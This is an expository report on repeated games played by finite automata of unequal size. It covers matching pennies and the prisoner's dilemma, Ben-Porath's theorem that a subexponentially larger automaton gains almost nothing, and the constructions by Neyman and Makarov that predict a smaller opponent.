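# Repeated games between finite automata of unequal size

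## Repeated games played by finite automata

In a repeated game, the same players play the same stage game many times, and each can base its next action on everything that has happened so far. Standard theory allows strategies of any complexity. In repeated games between finite automata, each player must instead choose a machine with a limited number of internal states before the first round, and the machine then makes every move. The number of states measures how complex a strategy the player can use. Much of the work on these games concerns players with unequal limits, and what the player with more states gains.

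Without such a limit the number of strategies is enormous. Suppose each player has two actions. A strategy must specify an action for round 1, one for each of the opponent's 2 possible actions in round 1, one for each of the 4 sequences the opponent may play in rounds 1 and 2, and so on. Over T rounds that makes 2^T − 1 instructions, so there are 2^(2^T − 1) strategies. Three rounds allow 128 strategies. For ten rounds the count has 308 digits, and for a hundred rounds it has about 4 × 10^29 digits. Neyman (1997) remarks in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that this is more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

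### The stage game and its repetition

A two-player stage game consists of a finite set of actions I for player 1, a finite set J for player 2, and a payoff to each player for every pair of actions. In a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single function g(i, j), the payoff to player 1, describes the whole game. The standard example is matching pennies. Each player shows heads or tails; player 2 wins 1 from player 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The payoffs to player 1 are:

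| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | −1 | +1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | +1 | −1 |

Player 2 wants to predict player 1, and player 1 wants to be unpredictable, so the game is a clean test of how much complexity helps a player in a conflict.

The prisoner's dilemma plays the same part for cooperation. Here each cell lists player 1's payoff first:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
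|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns one more by defecting, whatever the other player does (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). But if both defect, each earns 1 instead of the 3 they would each earn if both cooperated.

In the repeated game both players act at the same moment in each round and then learn what the other did. If they play i₁, j₁ in round 1, i₂, j₂ in round 2 and so on, player 1's average payoff over T rounds is

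(g(i₁, j₁) + g(i₂, j₂) + … + g(i_T, j_T)) / T.

When the game has no last round, the payoff is the limit of this average as T grows. With arbitrary strategies that limit may not exist, for example when the players alternate between good and bad stretches that keep getting longer. The limit always exists when the players use finite automata.

### Automata that play games

An automaton for player 1 consists of a finite set Q of states, an initial state q₁, an action function f that assigns an action f(q) to each state q, and a transition function h. If the automaton is in state q and the opponent plays j, the next state is h(q, j). In round 1, the automaton plays f(q₁) and the opponent plays some action j₁. The automaton then moves to state q₂ = h(q₁, j₁), plays f(q₂) in round 2, and so on. The current state is the automaton's only record of the past. The transition function does not take the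 automaton's own action as an input, because the state already determines that action.

Computer scientists know this device as a Moore machine, and Rubinstein (1986), in *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses it to draw two familiar strategies. Tit-for-tat cooperates in round 1 and afterwards repeats the opponent's last action. Permanent retaliation, which the literature also calls the grim strategy, cooperates until the opponent's first defection and defects forever after. Each takes two states, and the two machines differ in a single transition:

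| Automaton | State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | A (initial) | cooperate | A | B |
| | B | defect | A | B |
| Permanent retaliation | A (initial) | cooperate | A | B |
| | B | defect | B | B |

To see them at work, let player 2 use a three-state automaton that plays cooperate, cooperate, defect and then starts again, whatever player 1 does. An automaton that ignores its opponent like this is an oblivious automaton. With C for cooperate and D for defect, the first seven rounds go as follows, player 1's payoff again first:

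| Round | Player 2 | Tit-for-tat | Payoffs | Permanent retaliation | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | 3, 3 | C | 3, 3 |
| 2 | C | C | 3, 3 | C | 3, 3 |
| 3 | D | C | 0, 4 | C | 0, 4 |
| 4 | C | D | 4, 0 | D | 4, 0 |
| 5 | C | C | 3, 3 | D | 4, 0 |
| 6 | D | C | 0, 4 | D | 1, 1 |
| 7 | C | D | 4, 0 | D | 4, 0 |

When player 1 uses tit-for-tat, the moves in rounds 2 to 4 repeat forever and both players average 7/3. When player 1 uses permanent retaliation, the moves in rounds 4 to 6 repeat forever, and player 1 averages 3 while player 2 averages 1/3. Player 2 would have averaged 3 against either machine by always cooperating.

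### Why play ends in a cycle

Play between any two finite automata eventually repeats, as it does in the table. In each round, the two current states determine both players' actions, and the states and actions together determine the next pair of states. If player 1's automaton has k states and player 2's has m, there are only km possible pairs, so some pair must occur twice within the first km + 1 rounds. From the second occurrence on, play repeats what followed the first, in a cycle of length at most km.

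The limiting average payoff is then the average over one cycle, and the rounds before the cycle don't affect it. The lead-in and one cycle together last at most km rounds, so if R is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the stage game, the average over T rounds differs from the limit by at most kmR/T. For the machines above, k = 2, m = 3 and R = 4, so the average over 1,000 rounds is within 0.024 of its limit.

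Permanent retaliation and its opponent pass through all six pairs of states, three before the cycle and three in it. The cycle alone can also have the full length km. For example, if player 1 alternates between its two actions and player 2 repeats its three-round sequence, the joint pattern repeats every six rounds. An oblivious automaton's own sequence of actions eventually repeats with a period of at most its number of states.

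### Size as the number of continuations

Different automata can carry out the same strategy, for instance when one contains a state that play never reaches. The size of a strategy is therefore the number of states in the smallest automaton that carries it out.

We can also find the size of a strategy σ without using automata. After the opponent has played a sequence of actions w, σ prescribes a strategy for the rest of the game, called the continuation of σ after w. Neyman states that the number of distinct continuations of σ equals its size. The proof takes two steps.

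If two sequences w and w′ lead an automaton that carries out σ to the same state, it responds identically to the opponent from then on, so the continuations of σ after w and w′ are the same. Hence σ has no more continuations than the automaton has states. Conversely, an automaton with exactly one state per continuation can carry out σ. Its states are the continuations, and its initial state is σ itself. In state τ it plays the first action that τ prescribes, and if the opponent plays j, it moves to the continuation of τ after j.

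Tit-for-tat has two continuations: "cooperate, then copy" and "defect, then copy". A strategy that punishes a defection for three rounds and then forgives has four, because it must distinguish between three, two, one and no rounds of punishment remaining. "Cooperate for 99 rounds, then always defect" has 100, since a machine can count rounds only by changing state. Some strategies that are easy to describe have infinitely many continuations, so no finite automaton can play them. One example is "defect whenever the opponent has defected more often than it has cooperated". If the opponent opens with n defections, it must then cooperate n times before this strategy stops defecting, so each n gives a different continuation.

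Kalai and Stanford (1988), in *Finite Rationality and Interpersonal Complexity in Repeated Games*, define a strategy's complexity as the number of its continuations and identify this number with the size of the smallest automaton that implements the strategy. Gossner, Hernández and Peretz (2016), in *The complexity of interacting automata*, regard this identity as the foundation for measuring strategic complexity in states. The identity does show that the count is a property of the strategy, whichever automaton is used to implement it.

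The measure is still crude. Rubinstein calls it naive and points out that other measures might account for the complexity of the transition function. It also leaves out the work of finding a good strategy. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, separates the difficulty of finding a strategy from the difficulty of carrying it out. He assumes that a player can consider every strategy up to its limit, and gives the example of a player with unlimited abilities who has to act through a limited device such as a computer.

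A rival measure, bounded recall, limits how many of the most recent rounds a player can take into account. Ben-Porath prefers automata because they leave the player some freedom over what to retain. Permanent retaliation shows the difference. A player who recalls only the opponent's last n actions cannot carry it out for any n, since the offence eventually drops out of view, while an automaton needs one state to mark that the offence took place. (A player who also recalls its own actions can manage it, because its own defection in the previous round serves as the reminder.)

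### Choosing an automaton at random

There are only finitely many automata with a given number of states. With two actions per player, two states and a fixed initial state, there are 4 ways to assign the actions and 16 ways to draw the transitions, giving 64 machines that carry out 26 different strategies. For larger k, Gossner and colleagues count at most roughly k^k strategies in a two-action game. Because the number is finite, the choice of automata is itself an ordinary matrix game, with one row for each of player 1's machines and one column for each of player 2's. This report follows *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) in writing G(k, m) for this game when player 1 may use up to k states and player 2 up to m.

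In G(k, m) the players may randomize only in their choice of automaton, each drawing one deterministic machine before play begins. Player 1 needs to randomize in matching pennies because, if it always used the same k-state automaton, player 2 could win every round with k states of its own, as Ben-Porath shows for zero-sum games in general. Player 2 would copy the machine state for state, play the matching action in each state, and have the copy advance in step with the original.

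A little randomness is not enough to protect player 1. Suppose it tosses a coin before play to decide whether to start with heads or tails, and then alternates. Player 2 needs only two states to defeat both sequences. It starts with heads and then plays the opposite of player 1's last action. It may lose round 1, but it wins every later round, so player 1's average payoff tends to −1. To be safe, player 1 has to draw from so many different sequences that player 2's automaton cannot distinguish them.

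An automaton with internal randomness could toss a fresh coin in every round. In matching pennies, one state would then be enough to protect player 1 against an opponent of any size, so the main theorems exclude internal randomness. No mixed choice of finite deterministic automata reproduces such a machine exactly, because each automaton drawn produces an eventually periodic sequence against any fixed finite opponent, while a coin tossed forever almost surely does not.

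### The value and the pure maxmin

Two numbers mark the range within which a gap in size can matter. The first is the value of the stage game, the most that player 1 can guarantee on average in a single play when it randomizes:

value = max over p of min over j of Σᵢ p(i) g(i, j),

where p runs over the probability distributions on player 1's actions. In matching pennies, let p be the probability of heads. Player 1 expects 1 − 2p if player 2 shows heads and 2p − 1 if player 2 shows tails. The worse of the two is −|1 − 2p|, which is highest at p = 1/2, so the value is 0. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, player 2 can also hold player 1 down to the value by randomizing in its turn.

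The second number is the pure maxmin, which is what player 1 can guarantee if player 2 knows each action in advance:

pure maxmin = max over i of min over j of g(i, j).

In matching pennies a player 2 who knows the coming action always matches it, so the pure maxmin is −1.

Player 1 can secure at least the pure maxmin in G(k, m) with a single state, by repeating one action. In matching pennies, the pure maxmin is −1. When k = m, matching pennies is symmetric, because swapping the names of player 2's two actions gives player 2 the same aim as player 1. The value of G(k, k) is therefore 0. Additional states can't hurt player 2 in a zero-sum game, so for m ≥ k the value of G(k, m) lies between −1 and 0. If player 2 matches in a fraction s of the rounds, player 1 averages 1 − 2s, so an average of −0.5 means that player 2 guesses right in three quarters of the rounds.

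Some games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, have no such range. Suppose player 2 cared only about keeping player 1's payoff low. Player 1 could guarantee at least 1 by defecting in every round. Player 2 could always hold that payoff to 1 by defecting too, but could not push it lower even by knowing player 1's moves in advance, so both numbers are 1.

### How the subject began

The economist Herbert Simon had urged his colleagues since the 1950s to study "bounded rationality", or how people with limited reasoning ability make decisions. His ideas were widely recognized but had little effect on formal theory. Rubinstein attributed this to the lack of a natural way to model a decision procedure. Automata offered a way to do this, though he considered it somewhat artificial. Jacob Marschak and C. B. McGuire had suggested automata in unpublished notes. Robert Aumann then mentioned both automata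 and bounded recall in a survey that he first presented in August 1978, published in 1981 and later revised as *Repeated Games* (1985).

Two things led Neyman to the subject. He had worked with Jean-François Mertens on stochastic games, in which the players' actions also change the game they will face next, and no finite automaton could carry out the nearly optimal strategies they found. Then, in the spring of 1983, Alan Hoffman told him about engineers in the early 1950s who had played tic-tac-toe on SEAC, an early computer. Hoffman had wondered what game theorists would make of a fair game that becomes unfair when the players must act through limited programs.

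Neyman turned this into a problem that his student Elchanan Ben-Porath took up in a master's thesis. Ben-Porath asks how many states player 2 needs before it gains anything from player 1's limit of k states. In matching pennies, this means asking how large m must be, compared with k, before the value of G(k, m) falls noticeably below 0, and how much larger before it comes close to −1.

A second question is whether finite automata can cooperate in equilibrium. When unrestricted players repeat the prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, they defect in every round of every equilibrium. Neyman argued in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that limits on complexity, even very generous ones, can make cooperation an equilibrium although both players still strictly maximize their payoffs. Rubinstein, working independently, set no limit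 and instead slightly reduced players' payoffs for every state they keep. When complexity is limited, it must be settled how high the limits can be, relative to the number of rounds, before cooperation breaks down, and whether cooperation survives when one player's limit is far above the other's.

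## Why a moderately larger automaton gains almost nothing

Ben-Porath proved in his thesis that player 2 must be exponentially larger than player 1 to gain anything from player 1's limit. He first circulated the result in 1986 and published it in 1993. Suppose that m is at least k and subexponential in k, so that (log m)/k goes to zero as k grows. Then the value of G(k, m) converges to the value of the stage game. In matching pennies that value is 0, so player 2 guesses right about half the time, as it would with no advantage.

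In the published article, Ben-Porath stresses the case where m is a polynomial in k. If m = k^10, the ratio (log m)/k is 0.66 when k is 100, 0.013 when k is 10,000 and 0.0002 when k is a million. The theorem also covers m = 2^√k, which outgrows every polynomial, because the ratio is then 1/√k, which still tends to 0. It does not cover m = 2^(k/10), where the ratio is 0.1 for every k. Neyman and Spencer write the condition symmetrically, as (log m)/k + (log k)/m → 0, which rules out an exponential advantage for either player.

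### The proof

Let v be the value of the stage game and p a mix of actions that secures it. Before play begins, player 1 draws k actions independently from p. It then uses the oblivious automaton that repeats these k actions in order. This automaton has k states arranged in a ring, so it stays within player 1's limit. We call each run through the k actions a pass.

During the first pass, player 1 expects at least v in every round, however large player 2's automaton is. Player 2's action in round t can depend only on the t − 1 actions that player 1 has already played, and these carry no information about player 1's next action.

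By the second pass, player 2's automaton has received the whole sequence as input, so its state may hold information about what comes next. A larger automaton may hold more of this information, but the proof shows that with a subexponential number of states it cannot hold enough to gain much.

Take any automaton of player 2 and any one of its states. An automaton that starts from that state carries out one particular continuation strategy. Imagine this continuation playing one pass against a freshly drawn sequence. Player 1's expected payoff in each round, given everything so far, is again at least v. Azuma's inequality limits how far a sum of such payoffs can fall below its expected level. If R is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the stage game, it gives

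chance that player 1 averages less than v − ε over the pass ≤ exp(−2ε²k/R²).

Player 2's automaton has at most m continuations. The chance that the drawn sequence does badly against at least one of them is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, so it is at most

δ = m · exp(−2ε²k/R²).

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the sequence gives player 1 an average of at least v − ε against each of the m continuations. Player 1 then averages at least v − ε in every pass, whatever state player 2's machine is in when the pass begins. Otherwise, player 1 falls short of v by at most R per round. Its expected average is therefore at least v − ε − δR.

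The size of player 2's automaton, m, enters δ only as a factor, while player 1's size, k, is in the exponent. If ln m grows more slowly than k, δ goes to zero for every fixed ε, so player 1 secures nearly v. Since player 2 has at least k states, it can hold player 1 to nearly v in the same way, and the value of G(k, m) therefore approaches v.

This is Neyman's version of the proof. Ben-Porath's original argument uses frequencies. He calls a sequence "nice" if, among the rounds in which player 2 plays a given action, player 1's actions appear in roughly the proportions of p. In matching pennies, for example, player 1 shows heads in about half the rounds where player 2 shows heads, and in about half the rounds where player 2 shows tails. Ben-Porath proves that all but an exponentially small share of sequences are nice against a given continuation, and that player 1's average payoff is close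 to v whenever the sequence is nice. His version shows more clearly that player 2 fails to correlate its actions with player 1's.

### 10,000 states against 10^20

In matching pennies v = 0 and R = 2, so the bound for one continuation is exp(−ε²k/2). If player 1 has k = 10,000 states and the margin is ε = 0.1, the chance that a given continuation wins more than 0.1 per round over a pass is at most exp(−50), or about 2 in 10^22.

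If player 2 has an automaton with 10^20 states, 10^16 times as many as player 1 has, summing over the states gives δ ≈ 0.02. Even if player 2 won every round in the unlucky case, its average gain would be at most about 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.12, which means it would guess right in at most 56% of rounds.

The margin of 0.1 was an arbitrary choice. Choosing the best margin for each m gives slightly tighter limits, still with k = 10,000:

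| Player 2's states | Upper limit on its average gain | Upper limit on its share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 0.058 | 53% |
| 10^8 | 0.072 | 54% |
| 10^20 | 0.104 | 55% |
| 10^100 | 0.219 | 61% |

These are upper bounds on player 2's gain, and player 2 may not be able to reach them. In the top row, for example, the players are equal in size, so the true value is 0 by symmetry, but the bound is 0.058.

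The protection also depends on k being large. Against the same 10^20 states, a player 1 with a million states loses at most 0.011 per round. With 100 states the bound is useless, because the margin would have to be almost 1 before δ became small. The theorem is about limits, so it doesn't guarantee that a polynomial advantage is harmless at a particular small size.

Player 2's machine carries only its state from one pass to the next. That state is one of 10^20, or about 66 bits, while player 1's sequence consists of 10,000 independent coin tosses. If the machine stored 66 of the tosses and guessed the rest, it would gain no more than 0.0066 per round. It can use its states more cleverly, for instance by recording which of many prepared lists of guesses best fits the whole sequence, so the bound has to cover every such scheme.

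### Games with a last round

The argument so far concerns average payoffs in an infinitely repeated game. Neyman also gives a version for finitely many rounds. For every sufficiently small ε, if 1 < m ≤ exp(ε²k), player 1 can secure at least v − ε in the T-round game for every T.

This holds for every T because player 1 loses nothing on average in the first pass, which covers any game of k rounds or fewer. In a longer game, player 1 loses at most εk in each later pass, except with small probability δ. The same is true of a final pass cut short by the end of the game, since a shortfall of εk is even less likely over fewer rounds. If the T rounds contain c complete passes, then at most c passes add to the loss: the c − 1 complete passes after the first and possibly an incomplete one. The total loss is therefore at most cεk, which is no more than εT.

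The constant in Neyman's condition does not account for the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten would also multiply player 1's losses by ten, so the same ε could not serve for both games. The condition suits payoffs that span a range of 1. In matching pennies with payoffs of +1 and −1, Azuma's inequality only supports sizes for player 2's automaton well below exp(ε²k/2). For k = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the printed condition would allow player 2 about 10^43 states, but the calculation above stops working at about 10^21.

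Letting player 2 keep track of the round number without using states, as an ordinary automaton must, would not change the result either. Neyman points out that the theorem still holds if player 2 may use any strategy that has at most m different continuations after each round, even if the continuations change from round to round. The proof still has only m continuations to sum over at the start of each pass.

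### What the extra states do buy

A modest size advantage does free the larger player from having to randomize. Neyman shows that if k log k is small compared with m, player 2 can hold player 1 to nearly the value of the stage game by repeating one fixed sequence of actions forever.

The proof again draws a sequence at random and adds up the probabilities of the ways it might fail, but now there are more of them. A single fixed sequence has to do well against all of player 1's automata at once, whereas a sequence that player 1 draws afresh for each play only has to do well on average against each automaton that player 2 might choose. Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, counts k^(2k+1) · 2^k automata for player 1 in matching pennies, because there are k possible initial states, k^(2k) ways to draw the transitions and 2^k ways to assign the actions. The sequence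 must be much longer than the logarithm of this number, which grows like 2k log k.

Suppose player 1 has 100 states, which gives it about 10^432 automata to choose from. Let player 2 toss a coin 200,000 times and write down the results. The chance that a given automaton of player 1 averages more than 0.1 in a pass against this list is at most exp(−1,000), or about 5 in 10^435. The chance that any of the automata does so is therefore below 1%. This means that more than 99% of all lists of this length hold every automaton to an average of at most 0.1, and player 2 can pick one of these lists and use it in every match.

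Player 2 could even publish the list. Player 1 would know every coming action and would still guess right in at most 55% of rounds, because none of its automata has enough states to use the information. (Checking that a particular list is a good one is another matter, given the number of automata. The proof only establishes that most lists are.)

There is no gain in payoff, since player 2 holds player 1 to about the same value as it could by drawing at random. The fixed list would also fail badly against an opponent with a free clock. Neyman notes that such an opponent needs only a single continuation per round to beat any fixed sequence, because it can play the right reply in each round.

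### What the smaller player needs

Player 1 has to keep the sequence it has drawn secret. If player 2 knows the sequence, it can copy the ring of k states and win every round. Player 2 may still know that player 1 draws k actions at random, and with what probabilities.

How long the secret lasts depends on the opponent's memory. *On Finite Strategy Sets for Finitely Repeated Zero-Sum Games* (O'Connell and Stearns, 2003) studies games in which player 1 may randomize over only K strategies, while player 2 has no limit and knows which K strategies they are. It proves that player 1 loses nothing by ignoring player 2's actions. Suppose player 1 plans one continuation if player 2's last action was heads and another if it was tails. Player 2 will reply optimally to either continuation, and the rest of the game is the same in both cases, so player 1 may as well use the better continuation in both.

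In matching pennies, if player 2 has enough memory to learn player 1's strategy, player 1 should use all its randomness in the opening rounds. With K = 2^b strategies it can play b unpredictable rounds, after which player 2 knows the strategy and wins every round. If b = 10,000 and the game lasts a million rounds, player 1 breaks even over the first 10,000 rounds and loses the other 990,000, for an average payoff of −0.99. An automaton with 10^20 states cannot store those 10,000 coin tosses, so player 1 can repeat the same sequence indefinitely without becoming predictable.

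The theorem gives the payoff player 1 can secure by playing well, but it guarantees nothing to a player that randomizes badly. Suppose player 1 has 10,000 states but draws heads with probability 0.6. A one-state automaton that always shows heads will win about 60% of rounds, for an average gain of 0.2. Or suppose player 1 tosses a fair coin only 20 times and keeps repeating those 20 results. Player 2 can record the first 20 rounds and replay them. This takes about 2^20 states for recording and 20 × 2^20 for replaying, or 22 million in total, well below k² = 100 million. So with only a polynomial advantage in size, player 2 can win almost every round against a player that uses its states poorly.

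A zero-sum game typically has no equilibrium unless the players can randomize, so the question of value hardly arises without a random choice of automata. Ben-Porath explains that this is why Kalai and Stanford's result does not apply here. They do not let players choose their automata at random, and they found that the robust equilibria of two-player games generally pair strategies of equal complexity, which seems to imply that complexity brings no advantage even when the gap is enormous. In Ben-Porath's model, player 2 does profit from a large enough gap, and most of the analysis concerns how large the gap can grow before player 1 can no longer prevent this by randomizing.

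### Coins inside the machine

All of this assumes that player 1 randomizes once, before play begins. If its automaton has internal randomness, a single state that draws from p in each round secures v against an opponent of any size, in any zero-sum stage game. For this reason, Neyman calls the theory of two-player zero-sum games with such automata "trivial and not of much interest".

Some models fix the action in each state and randomize the transitions instead, but this makes little difference. For matching pennies, the automaton then needs two states, one for heads and one for tails, and moves to either with equal probability after each round. Player 2 can predict the opening move, because the initial state is fixed, but cannot predict any later move.

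The theorem matters for players whose devices cannot produce fresh randomness during play. It shows that a single random draw of k actions, made in advance, is almost as good as randomizing in every round, as long as the opponent's size is subexponential in k.

### States and memory

Whether an advantage counts as moderate depends on the unit of measurement, and O'Connell and Stearns argue that the number of states is a poor one. They compare three ways to play matching pennies, with N = 2^20, or about a million:

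- Show heads in every Nth round and tails in all others. A program needs 20 bits of memory to keep count, and the automaton has N states.
- Repeat a random table of N heads and tails. The automaton again has N states, but the program has to store the table, which takes over a million bits.
- Show heads for N rounds and then repeat whatever the opponent did N rounds earlier. This takes the same million bits, now in memory that the program can overwrite, and the automaton has 2^N states.

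Two strategies with the same number of states can thus differ exponentially in memory, and vice versa. Player 1's defence in the theorem is like the random table, since a ring of k random actions takes k bits to store. An automaton with 2^k states may also need only k bits. O'Connell and Stearns conclude that Ben-Porath's proof does not show that player 2 needs more memory than player 1, let alone exponentially more. In the example with 10,000 states, player 1 may even use more memory than player 2, since it stores a table of 10,000 bits while a machine with 10^20 states may need only 67.

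Ben-Porath extended his result to other measures of complexity, but the extension does not cover memory measured in bits. It covers any measure that we can convert into a number of states, and back, by functions g for which ln g(k) is at most a polynomial in ln k. Polynomials meet this condition, and so do some functions that grow a little faster. The conversion from bits to states does not meet it, because k bits can give 2^k states, and the logarithm of 2^k is proportional to k, which grows faster than any polynomial in ln k.

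The conclusion is quite different for memory. O'Connell and Stearns cite a 1989 result by Stearns that if player 1 has n bits of memory, player 2 can drive player 1's payoff down to the pure maxmin with a memory only a constant factor larger. Stearns let the players compute for a very long time between moves, whereas an automaton has to make each move in a single step. O'Connell and Stearns concede that the strategies are extremely impractical.

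## How an exponentially larger automaton learns to predict its opponent

With enough states, player 2 can hold player 1 to the pure maxmin. In matching pennies, player 2 then wins all but a finite number of early rounds, for an average gain of 1 per round, the maximum possible. Ben-Porath proves that some finite size always suffices, but the automaton in his proof grows faster than exponentially in k. Later work reduces the number of states to about 2^k in matching pennies, which is roughly the minimum for nearly perfect prediction.

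### Working through a list of opponents

If player 2 knows player 1's automaton, it needs only a block, meaning a k-state copy of that automaton that plays the best reply in each state. Each state of a block includes a prediction of player 1's next action, and play stays inside the block as long as the predictions are right.

Player 2 does not know which automaton it faces, but there are only finitely many. Number them from 1 to N and give each one a block. Player 2 starts in block 1, and whenever player 1 makes a move that the current block did not predict, player 2 goes to the start of the next block.

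There is a difficulty with this plan. By the time player 2 reaches block 500, automaton 500 has already played some rounds and may no longer be in its initial state, so a copy that starts from the initial state would be out of step. But everything is deterministic, so player 2 can work out the right state in advance. It builds the blocks in order, and before building block p it runs automaton p against the p − 1 blocks that already exist. There are two possible outcomes:

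- Automaton p stays in one of the existing blocks forever. Player 2 then already predicts it correctly from some round on, and doesn't need a block for it.
- Automaton p makes an unpredicted move in each of the p − 1 blocks. Player 2 notes which state the automaton is in when it leaves the last of them, and block p copies automaton p from that state.

Against automaton p, player 2 therefore makes at most p − 1 wrong predictions. After the last wrong prediction, it plays a best reply in every round, so player 1 never again gets more than the pure maxmin. This argument slightly simplifies Ben-Porath's proof, where the next block also depends on the state and the move that refuted the prediction. Both versions need at most k states for each automaton on the list.

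In the smallest case, player 1 has one state and can only show heads forever or tails forever. Player 2 needs two states, one for each possibility. It shows heads until it sees tails, and then shows tails forever.

Player 2 may well settle in a block that it built for an automaton other than the one player 1 is using. Suppose two of player 1's possible automata behave alike as long as player 2 matches their coins, and differ only after a mismatch. Once player 2 matches every coin, it can no longer tell the two automata apart and doesn't need to.

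In matching pennies the list contains k^(2k+1) · 2^k automata, so the blocks take up to k^(2k+2) · 2^k states. For k = 10 that is about 10^25. Much of the list repeats the same strategies with the states numbered differently. Even with the initial state fixed, a strategy that needs ten states appears 9! = 362,880 times. Listing each strategy once brings the total below 3 × 10^18 states, but the logarithm of the total still grows like k log k. The theorem about moderate advantages only covers sizes whose logarithm grows more slowly than k, so Ben-Porath's two results don't settle what happens when m is an ordinary exponential such as 3^k.

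### Guessing a path

Neyman closes most of this gap with a construction that uses fewer states. It works because player 2 needs to know only what player 1's automaton does when player 2 always plays a best reply, not the whole automaton.

Suppose player 2 always answers a given action of player 1 with the same best reply. When player 1's automaton is in state q, it plays f(q), player 2 plays its reply to f(q), and the two actions determine the automaton's next state. The next state therefore depends only on the current one. If the automaton has k states, then within k rounds it must return to a state it has already visited, and from then on it repeats the same cycle.

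To describe this path, player 2 needs the next k actions and the point at which they start to repeat. In matching pennies there are 2^k possible lists of actions and k possible points at which the repetition can start, so there are k · 2^k possible descriptions. For k = 10, that is 10,240 descriptions, compared with about 10^24 automata.

Player 2 prepares a long series of attempts before play begins. Each attempt has k positions. For each position player 2 draws a guess of player 1's action at random, with all actions equally likely, and for each attempt it draws one of the k positions as the return point. During play there is no further randomness. In every position player 2 plays the best reply to its guess, and then moves as follows:

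| Player 1's action | Current position | Next position |
|---|---|---|
| As guessed | Any but the last | The next position of the same attempt |
| As guessed | The last | The return point of the same attempt |
| Not as guessed | Any | The first position of the next attempt |

If the final attempt fails, player 2 goes back to the start of the series.

In this example, player 1 has three states, A, B and C, and shows heads in A and C and tails in B. It starts in A and always moves from A to B. From B it moves to C if player 2 shows tails and to A otherwise. From C it moves to B if player 2 shows heads and to A otherwise. Player 2's first attempt is heads, heads, tails with return point 1, and its second is heads, tails, heads with return point 2.

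| Round | Player 1's state | Player 1's coin | Attempt and position | Player 2's coin | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | heads | 1, position 1 | heads | player 2 |
| 2 | B | tails | 1, position 2 | heads | player 1 |
| 3 | A | heads | 2, position 1 | heads | player 2 |
| 4 | B | tails | 2, position 2 | tails | player 2 |
| 5 | C | heads | 2, position 3 | heads | player 2 |
| 6 | B | tails | 2, position 2 | tails | player 2 |
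| 7 | C | heads | 2, position 3 | heads | player 2 |

Rounds 6 and 7 repeat forever. When the second attempt began, player 1 was in state A, and only one of the eight possible lists of three coins and one of the three return points would have worked, so the chance of success was 1/24.

Whatever state player 1's automaton is in when an attempt begins, the attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/(k · 2^k). A wrong return point may go unnoticed at first. But an attempt has k positions and player 1's automaton has k states, so if the guesses hold for more than k² rounds, some pair of position and state has occurred twice and player 2 will keep winning forever.

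The guesses in different attempts are independent, so the chance that ℓ attempts all fail is at most

(1 − 1/(k · 2^k))^ℓ ≈ exp(−ℓ/(k · 2^k)).

If player 2 prepares K · k · 2^k attempts, the probability that they all fail is about exp(−K). Each attempt takes k states, so the automaton has K · k² · 2^k states. In a stage game where player 1 has m actions, m^k replaces 2^k.

Player 2 guesses at random because trying the 10,240 descriptions for k = 10 in a fixed order, which would take only about 100,000 states, may not work. Many different opponents pass through the same attempt, each in its own state. The description that fits an opponent's path now may be one that player 2 already tried when the opponent was in another state and the description did not fit. A new random guess has the same chance of success whatever state the opponent is in.

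Neyman's theorem follows from this construction. If m is at least exp(Ck) for some constant C greater than the natural logarithm of the number of player 1's actions, the value of G(k, m) converges to the pure maxmin as k grows. In matching pennies, 2.001^k states are enough for large k, because 2.001^k eventually outgrows k² · 2^k. For a failure chance of 1%, this happens at about k = 46,000.

The construction needs a very large number of states for all but the smallest opponents. Against a player 1 with 10,000 states, it needs more than 10^3000. If player 2 has 10^100 states instead, the limits worked out earlier imply that it guesses right at most 61% of the time.

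### A single machine that always wins

In Neyman's construction, Player 2 chooses its automaton at random, and any particular choice may fail against some opponents. Makarov shows that random choice is unnecessary in matching pennies, which he calls odds and evens. For every k, there is one deterministic automaton that wins all but finitely many rounds against every k-state automaton, and its number of states is 2^k times a polynomial in k.

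We can show that such a machine exists by giving Neyman's player 2 more attempts and adding up the chances of failure over all opponents. With k = 10 and 600,000 attempts, the automaton has 6 million states, and its chance of failing against a given opponent is at most exp(−600,000/10,240), or about 4 in 10^26. There are about 10^24 opponents, so the chance that it fails against at least one of them is below 4%. More than 96% of the possible draws therefore beat every 10-state automaton, and player 2 can pick one of these and always use it. For general k, the same calculation gives about 2k³ · ln k · 2^k states.

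Makarov presented his theorem in May 2020 as a significant improvement on Ben-Porath's result in this special case, and conjectured that the approach would extend to all zero-sum games. He last revised the preprint seven weeks after posting it, and its record now carries his comment that all its main results "were proven before on a higher level of generality", as an anonymous reviewer had pointed out. He doesn't name the earlier work or withdraw any theorem as false. Neyman's lemma at least comes very close, since it holds for every zero-sum game and needs only the addition above to yield a deterministic machine.

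The preprint also gives a lower bound. Any automaton that beats every k-state machine at matching pennies has at least 2^k · (1 − o(1)) states, where o(1) goes to zero as k grows. The upper and lower bounds therefore differ only by a polynomial factor.

The lower bound follows from counting cyclic strings. Suppose player 1 repeats a string of k coins forever. If player 2 beats this string, then from some round on it matches every coin. Player 1's coin is then always the same as player 2's, so player 2's current state determines every coin it plays from then on. Two different future sequences therefore require two different states.

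Consider the strings of length k that are not repetitions of a shorter string. Player 2 needs k states for each of them, one for every place in the string where the future sequence can begin. Strings that are rotations of each other can share the same k states, so we count each set of rotations once. OEIS's *A001037*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives this number as 99 for k = 10. Direct calculation agrees:

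(2^10 − 2^5 − 2^2 + 2^1)/10 = 990/10 = 99.

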